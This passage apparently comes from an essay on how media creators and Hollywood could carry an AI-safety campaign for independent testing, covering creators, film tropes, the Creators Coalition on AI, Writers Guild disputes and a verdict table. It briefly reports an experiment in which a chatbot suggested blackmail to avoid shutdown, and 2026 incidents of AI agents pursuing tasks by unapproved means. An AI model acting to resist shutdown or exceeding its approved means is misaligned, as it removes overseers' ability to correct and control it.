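A campaign that borrows a creator's audience also relies on what the creator thinks. Hank Green, who presents *SciShow*, said after the sponsored episode that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". An actor on *Cheers* could hand over the car keys without holding any particular view on drunk driving, but Green's followers watch him partly for his opinions and can easily find this one.

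Competition for clicks affects the message too. Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper. The video then got 10 million views, about the size of *The Pitt*'s audience, so online video can sometimes match a television hit. But the extra views rewarded Spartz for frightening people more rather than for showing them what to do.

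The advantage of small channels is that they reach people who would never choose a video about AI safety. Janet Oganah took part in an eight-week fellowship that required creators to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. About 70 per cent of her TikTok audience are women, many from East Africa and the African diaspora, and she usually talks about AI and jobs. A hundred creators like her could reach a large and varied public. But unlike viewers of the three networks, their viewers wouldn't know that everyone else had heard the same message.

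### What a line of script can carry

Climate campaigners struggle to get their subject mentioned at all, but AI has been central to film plots for decades. The usual plot, which writers already find dramatic, is about a machine that turns on its makers, like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* or Skynet in the *Terminator* films.

In the films, Skynet becomes self-aware and decides to exterminate humanity, and a few heroes fight it. That plot teaches audiences little about the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents pursued tasks that people had given them by means nobody had approved, and which raised questions about testing and supervision. The films may even make the risk easier to dismiss. One researcher in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey wrote of being worried not about a "HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario" but only about how people would use much stupider systems.

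A short line could carry a better message. When a hospital, police force or law firm in a series buys an AI system, a character could ask, "Who outside the company has tested it?" The scene would hardly change, and if characters in ten series asked the same thing, independent testing might start to look normal. Winsten wanted to create a similar kind of norm, but this one applies to institutions and gives viewers nothing to do themselves.

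Explaining why an advanced system might escape human control takes longer. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the AI safety group Palisade Research, told the creators in Oganah's fellowship that the field's technical terms mean nothing to ordinary people. He prefers to tell strangers, "I think we might all die." People do ask him to go on, but a character in a hospital drama couldn't say that in passing. The writer would have to make it the subject of the episode.

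Hollywood's most influential recent story about AI may have been "Joan Is Awful", a 2023 episode of *Black Mirror* about Hollywood itself. In it, a streaming service uses AI to turn an ordinary woman's life into a nightly series in which she is the villain. RealClearBooks' *What Hollywood Is Missing About A.I* says the episode became a talking point during that year's strikes, as a worst case of studios' indifference to ethics and quality.

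### Hollywood's own quarrel with AI

Film and television workers have a personal reason to care about AI, which they did not have for promoting designated drivers. The strongest sign of this is the Creators Coalition on AI, which 18 film, television and media professionals announced in December 2025. PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) reports more than 500 signatories, including actors, writers, directors and executives. The coalition's founders had already spent over six months talking to all the major Hollywood unions, guilds, studios and agencies, according to downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam*.

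The coalition's four priorities are consent and payment for the use of creative work, protection for jobs, safeguards against misuse and fake likenesses, and human authorship. None of them is about catastrophe. The coalition describes its position as "not a full rejection of AI". One of its founders, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, says the threat comes from AI companies' business practices rather than the technology itself.

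The Writers Guild has similar concerns. Written By, the Guild's magazine, explains that the 2023 contract stops studios from forcing writers to use AI or paying them less to rewrite its output. The Guild calls AI companies' training on scripts "mass theft" and has urged the studios, which own the copyright, to act. *Creators Praise Sens. Schiff and Curtis' Bipartisan CLEAR Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, reports that more than 25 other groups support a bill that would make companies disclose the copyrighted works they train on.

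Some of this anger may extend to catastrophic risk, which would help safety campaigners. Writers and campaigners distrust the same companies and want legislators to make those companies more open. Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026), from a small AI news site, lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA as a supporter of a declaration that calls for a ban on superintelligence, a demand that goes well beyond protecting members' pay.

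But Hollywood could win everything it wants on copyright without making AI any safer, because a company that paid for every script it used would be no less likely to lose control of its next model. The two complaints are also hard to combine. The Guild argues that generative AI gets all its value from stolen work and can never be a writer. Someone who accepts this may find it hard to believe that the same technology could overpower humanity, and may think the warning is advertising.

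The studios' interests are more mixed than the writers'. When OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2, the studios' trade association demanded that the company stop copying their films and characters. A couple of months later, Disney agreed to let Sora use its characters as part of a deal to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Amazon owns a film studio and a streaming service and also develops AI models. If either company were offered a drama about a reckless AI developer, its executives would have to consider the interests of a partner or a sister division, though this doesn't prove they would turn it down. Broadcasters that sold beer advertising were in a similar position.

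But a campaign doesn't need the support of the whole industry. Winsten relied heavily on Grant Tinker, and climate campaigners on the Lears. Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once* and helped found the Creators Coalition, has the contacts. He was also a producer of *The AI Doc*, a film about catastrophic risk, so his interest clearly goes beyond copyright.

### A verdict on each condition

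These verdicts are for a campaign whose goal is independent safety testing. They use the same standards as the verdicts on the earlier campaigns. For example, AI risk, like distracted driving, only partly meets the condition on concern.

| Condition | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Partly met | The super PACs stop fighting safety rules, or persuade much of the public to oppose them |
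| Concern | Partly met | A lasting organisation forms around people whom an out-of-control system has harmed |
| Channels | Unmet | Several large streaming services and video platforms promote the same message together |
| Script | Partly met | Viewers come to recognise a question about testing as easily as "who's driving?" |
| Insiders | Met | Kwan and the few people like him move on, or studios' deals with AI companies make them less welcome |
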